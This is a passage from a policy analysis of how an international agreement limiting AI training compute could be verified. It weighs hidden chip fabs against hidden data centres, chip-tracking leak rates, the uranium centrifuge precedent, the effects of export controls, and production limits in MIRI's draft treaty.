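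As a fab gets smaller, its electricity and water use become less useful as evidence faster than other signs do. A 4 MW load is normal for a mid-sized factory, though a small fab would use more electricity per wafer than a large one because its air filters run all day regardless of output. Water use is even weaker evidence, since a fab can recycle much of it.

Machine purchases are a more reliable sign of a new fab. Even a tiny plant needs at least one of every kind of machine, including those for etching, deposition, polishing, cleaning and inspection, so it has to buy dozens of types. Research pilot lines, which have roughly one machine of each type, fill thousands of square metres and cost billions of dollars. Any supplier that saw the whole list of purchases would find it odd. A careful buyer would therefore split the orders among several companies, or take the machines from an older fab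 that is closing.

Servicing is a strong sign that EUV machines are in use, because they depend on ASML's own engineers, but a weak sign for older equipment. An investigation by the US House Select Committee on competition with China found gaps in servicing rules and verification that help restricted machines in China keep running. Photoresist purchases are also a stronger sign for EUV than for DUV, because only a few companies, mostly Japanese, sell EUV photoresists, while hundreds of ordinary fabs buy DUV photoresists.

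In theory, staff are hard to replace and hard to hide. EMSNow's *China’s Chips Manhattan Project And The Semiconductor Skills Race* notes that even a partly working EUV prototype takes thousands of specialists. The Shenzhen team still kept its machine secret for months. Engineers who can run a 7 nm-class DUV line are more common than EUV specialists, so fewer people would notice if they left the job market.

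Even a small hidden plant could make a significant number of AI chips. At 12 H100-equivalents per wafer, 1,000 wafers a month would supply 12,000 H100-equivalents a month. About eight days of output would be enough for a training run of 10^25 operations, but a run of 10^27 would require more than two years of output. The owner would also need memory from a second hidden plant or a stockpile.

The easiest place to hide such a line is inside a known fab. Satellite images would show a chip factory where everyone expects one, and the line's power, water and chemicals would be included in the larger plant's bills. The wafer bridge that SemiAnalysis found between two SMIC buildings shows how easily one site can share capacity with another. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem. The IAEA's Additional Protocols now require states to declare certain non-nuclear buildings, such as those next to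 a nuclear site, as Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*. A chip agreement would need to cover older fabs in the same way.

### Does counting chips outlast the search for data centres?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so an agreement that limits computing would have to lower its limit over time. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten argue that controlling chip production will remain effective at lower limits than searching for hidden data centres will. They compare the two by looking for the limit below which each stops working.

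For data centres, they put that point at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws about 10 MW and usually needs a row of large cooling towers to remove the heat. The building may cover only 2,000 m², and just 3% of American commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower, so the site stands out from above. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container, and its power use is similar to that of millions of businesses.

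They think new chips are different because inspectors follow each one from the factory. A lower limit doesn't make any single chip harder to track, so they call the method "in principle threshold-agnostic". They accept that hidden fabs become more feasible as the limit falls. But they expect such fabs to remain larger and easier to find than the data centres that matter at the same limit, so the search for data centres would fail first.

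The figure of 10,000 is weakly supported because it relies on one open-source image classifier, which found every facility above 10 MW in its sample but missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, similarly judges that sites of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but that it is unclear whether sites of 1,000 are. A determined state could hide larger sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that 100,000 H100-equivalents could run under the sea, though only under demanding conditions, and that underground sites would be much easier to maintain.

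Their claim about fabs is right about floor space but not about electricity. Making 3,200 H100-equivalents in a year takes only about 22 wafers a month, while running them takes over 3 MW, so the data centre could easily draw more power than the fab. The fab would still need a full set of machines and thousands of square metres. Inspectors would also have fewer sites to check. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, whereas industry directories list roughly 1,500 chip fabs and production lines of every kind, few enough for inspectors to visit them all.

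The claim that chip tracking doesn't depend on the limit is harder to accept. Suppose the world makes *P* H100-equivalents a year, a share *e* of them escapes the count, and a forbidden run needs *N*. A year's leak is too small for the run only if

*e* < *N* / *P*.

With 33 million H100-equivalents made in 2026, about 1% of those chips could leak without undermining a limit of 10^27 operations, but only one in 10,000 could leak under a limit of 10^25. Production control therefore becomes less effective as the limit falls or output grows.

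Present transfer controls don't meet even the looser of those standards. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence, from indictments and press investigations, that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. That is 1.5% of all the chips sold by then, and Epoch's median estimate of the true total is over 3%. A treaty with a register and inspectors should reduce smuggling, but nobody has shown that one can reduce it a hundredfold.

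Hidden fabs for frontier AI chips look infeasible today. Scher and Thiergart also consider a covert chip supply chain very difficult to build, and think that regulations backed by whistleblower programmes may be enough to catch one. But a strict limit could be broken without frontier chips, and a production line could be hidden inside an older fab without a secret building. A government outside the agreement would not need to hide its production.

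Their other premise is that the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. They support it with today's market shares, which are weak evidence about the future. The premise is probably right for companies outside China until about 2030, when TSMC should still have more than three-quarters of advanced logic. It is less true of manufacturing sites, and least true of China. MIRI wants its agreement to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades, and no forecast of chip manufacturing extends that far.

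If production control holds, inspectors have to find the hidden stock only once, because it can't grow. AI Futures, the forecasting group behind a proposed US–Chinese deal called Plan A, expects that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The other 1.5% of today's stock would be about 630,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^27 operations each. Dispersal is dangerous mostly because a hidden fab or a rival chain could keep adding to that stock. Governments would then have to repeat the search every year, and the new chips could go to sites too small to find.

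### The centrifuge precedent

Uranium enrichment went from huge plants to small ones within a few decades. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Early plants forced uranium gas through porous barriers, a method called gaseous diffusion. If each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to the rest by *α*, the ratio must rise from *R*₁ to *R*₂ in at least

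ln(*R*₂ / *R*₁) / ln *α*

stages. For diffusion, *α* is at most about 1.0043, so a plant needs at least 1,660 stages. A gas centrifuge spins the gas and can reach an *α* of 1.3 or more, so 27 stages are enough. It also uses about a fiftieth of the electricity for the same enrichment.

Gaseous diffusion plants for enriching uranium were usually hard to hide. The first large American one, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, was half a mile long, and American intelligence had photographed China's plant at Lanzhou before China tested its first bomb in 1964. Argentina, however, built a diffusion plant in secret and surprised Washington by announcing it in 1983. Centrifuge halls have surprised people much more often. An Iranian opposition group revealed the site at Natanz in 2002, and in 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, a complex that satellites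 had watched for years.

Governments adapted by tracking centrifuge parts as well as buildings. In 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge components to Libya, which had bought them from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. He had taken the designs from a Dutch enrichment programme in the 1970s. The case of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen is fairly similar, which suggests that a monitoring body should track mirrors, light sources and etching chambers as well as complete machines.

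The centrifuge precedent fits less well on size. A few hundred centrifuges make a useful unit, and a state can add more later. Nobody has found a way to make a fab that small, and a better lithography machine would replace only one of the many kinds of equipment inside. DUV multi-patterning, the easiest technology to get, also requires a larger plant. A rival that relies on it, as SMIC does, needs nearly four times as many wafers as TSMC for the same computing power.

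Better training methods may be the closer equivalent of the centrifuge. If they cut the computing needed for a dangerous model to a tenth, a hidden fab needs to make only a tenth as many wafers. Inspectors would then face the same problem as at Natanz, where a plant small enough to hide could produce enough material, even if chipmaking technology had not changed.

### Do export controls create rival chains?

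Some critics argue that controls speed up the dispersal of chipmaking, which would make verification harder. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has an obvious interest, said in 2025 that the American controls had failed because they spurred Chinese competitors. After losing access to TSMC in 2020, Huawei moved to SMIC and began backing its own fabs. Chinese toolmakers also gained customers that used to prefer American machines. The rule of November 2026 could have a similar effect, since a Chinese phone-chip designer that can't get deliveries from TSMC has good reason to turn to SMIC.

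But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. Chinese institutes were also working on EUV before the Dutch government held up ASML's licence in 2019. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* endorses RAND analyst Gerard DiPippo's view that Chinese governments will keep supporting high-tech industries even if the economy stays weak.

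The sale of Nvidia's H200 offered a rough test of whether export controls are the main reason for China's pursuit of self-reliance in chips. When Trump decided in December 2025 to allow the sale, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases and to keep some approved chips out of subsidy programmes, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025). If controls were the main reason, Beijing should have welcomed the chips. But a government that has lost its supplier once may not trust the supply again, so the episode also fits the critics' argument.

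CFR noted in late 2025 that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and expected the gap to reach seventeen times by 2027. It credited equipment controls with keeping SMIC at 7 nm. IFP credited controls with preserving a fivefold American lead in AI supercomputing capacity. Both think tanks were arguing for keeping the controls, and neither figure shows how hard China would have tried to catch up without them.

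The two sides are partly answering different questions, since export controls have probably made China try harder to build its own chip supply chain and also made it less successful so far. Banning chip sales to China creates customers for Chinese chips, while banning sales of chipmaking machines makes those chips harder to produce. Machine controls are more useful for verification because they directly delay a second supply chain. But the longer they last, the stronger the case in Beijing for developing lithography that foreigners can't cut off.

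### Limits on machines and on output

Article VI of MIRI's draft makes a similar distinction between chips and machines:

| Transfer | Rule |
|---|---|
| AI chips within or between member states | Presumed approved, and tracked |
| Chipmaking machines for AI chips within or between member states | Needs the consensus of the Executive Council |
| AI chips or those machines to anyone outside | Presumed denied |
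| Other advanced chips and their machines to anyone outside | Only if the technical body authorises and tracks it |

According to the notes to MIRI's draft, an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many. The main fear is that a country will join, build a supply chain with the members' help, and then leave. The council therefore has to consider the risk that a buyer of chipmaking machines will divert them or withdraw from the agreement. The presumption of approval for chips is meant to reward members, and it might weaken the commercial case for a rival supply chain.

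The machine rule would slow dispersal almost everywhere. With only the US and China on the council at first, either could block a sale. Washington could keep SMIC from getting new tools, and Beijing could stop ASML from equipping TSMC's next fab in Arizona. Japan would need both countries' approval to equip Rapidus but would have no vote. The rule may also have a loophole. It covers sales and transfers, so a company that built a lithography machine for its own fab might claim that it had done neither. Article VI's general aim of preventing unmonitored supply chains would apply to that case, but the draft doesn't explain how.

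The council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit should allow for replacing old chips and "modest expansion", but prevent a stockpile that would shorten the time a breakout takes. About 42 million H100-equivalents existed in September 2026. If chips last three to six years, replacing them would take 7 to 14 million a year, compared with the 33 million made in 2026.

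Most of today's AI chip capacity would then stand idle or switch to other products. The draft is meant to prevent excess capacity, but the limit it gives the council applies to production. A country that left could therefore raise its output to between two and five times the permitted level without buying any new machines. To prevent that, the council would need to have surplus lines dismantled, or at least sealed under inspection.

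Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe a stricter option, a moratorium on making new AI chips. They argue that rival states could easily verify it themselves, because fabs are large, expensive and fragile, and satellites and electricity use can show that one has shut down. These methods can confirm that a whole plant has closed, but not that a logic fab still making phone chips has stopped making AI chips.

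Breakout from idle capacity would at least give the other members some warning, because new wafers take months to become finished chips. Chips already in declared data centres are a faster route. A million H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^27 operations in about 29 days.

The researcher Tom Davidson calls such permitted but restricted computing power "dry tinder", in an objection to *Plan A* that AI Futures includes in its suggestions for further work. If the rules collapsed, owners could quickly redirect this computing power to forbidden research. Production limits would reduce it only gradually, as old chips wore out. In the first years of an agreement, protection against breakout would depend mainly on being able to switch off existing chips.
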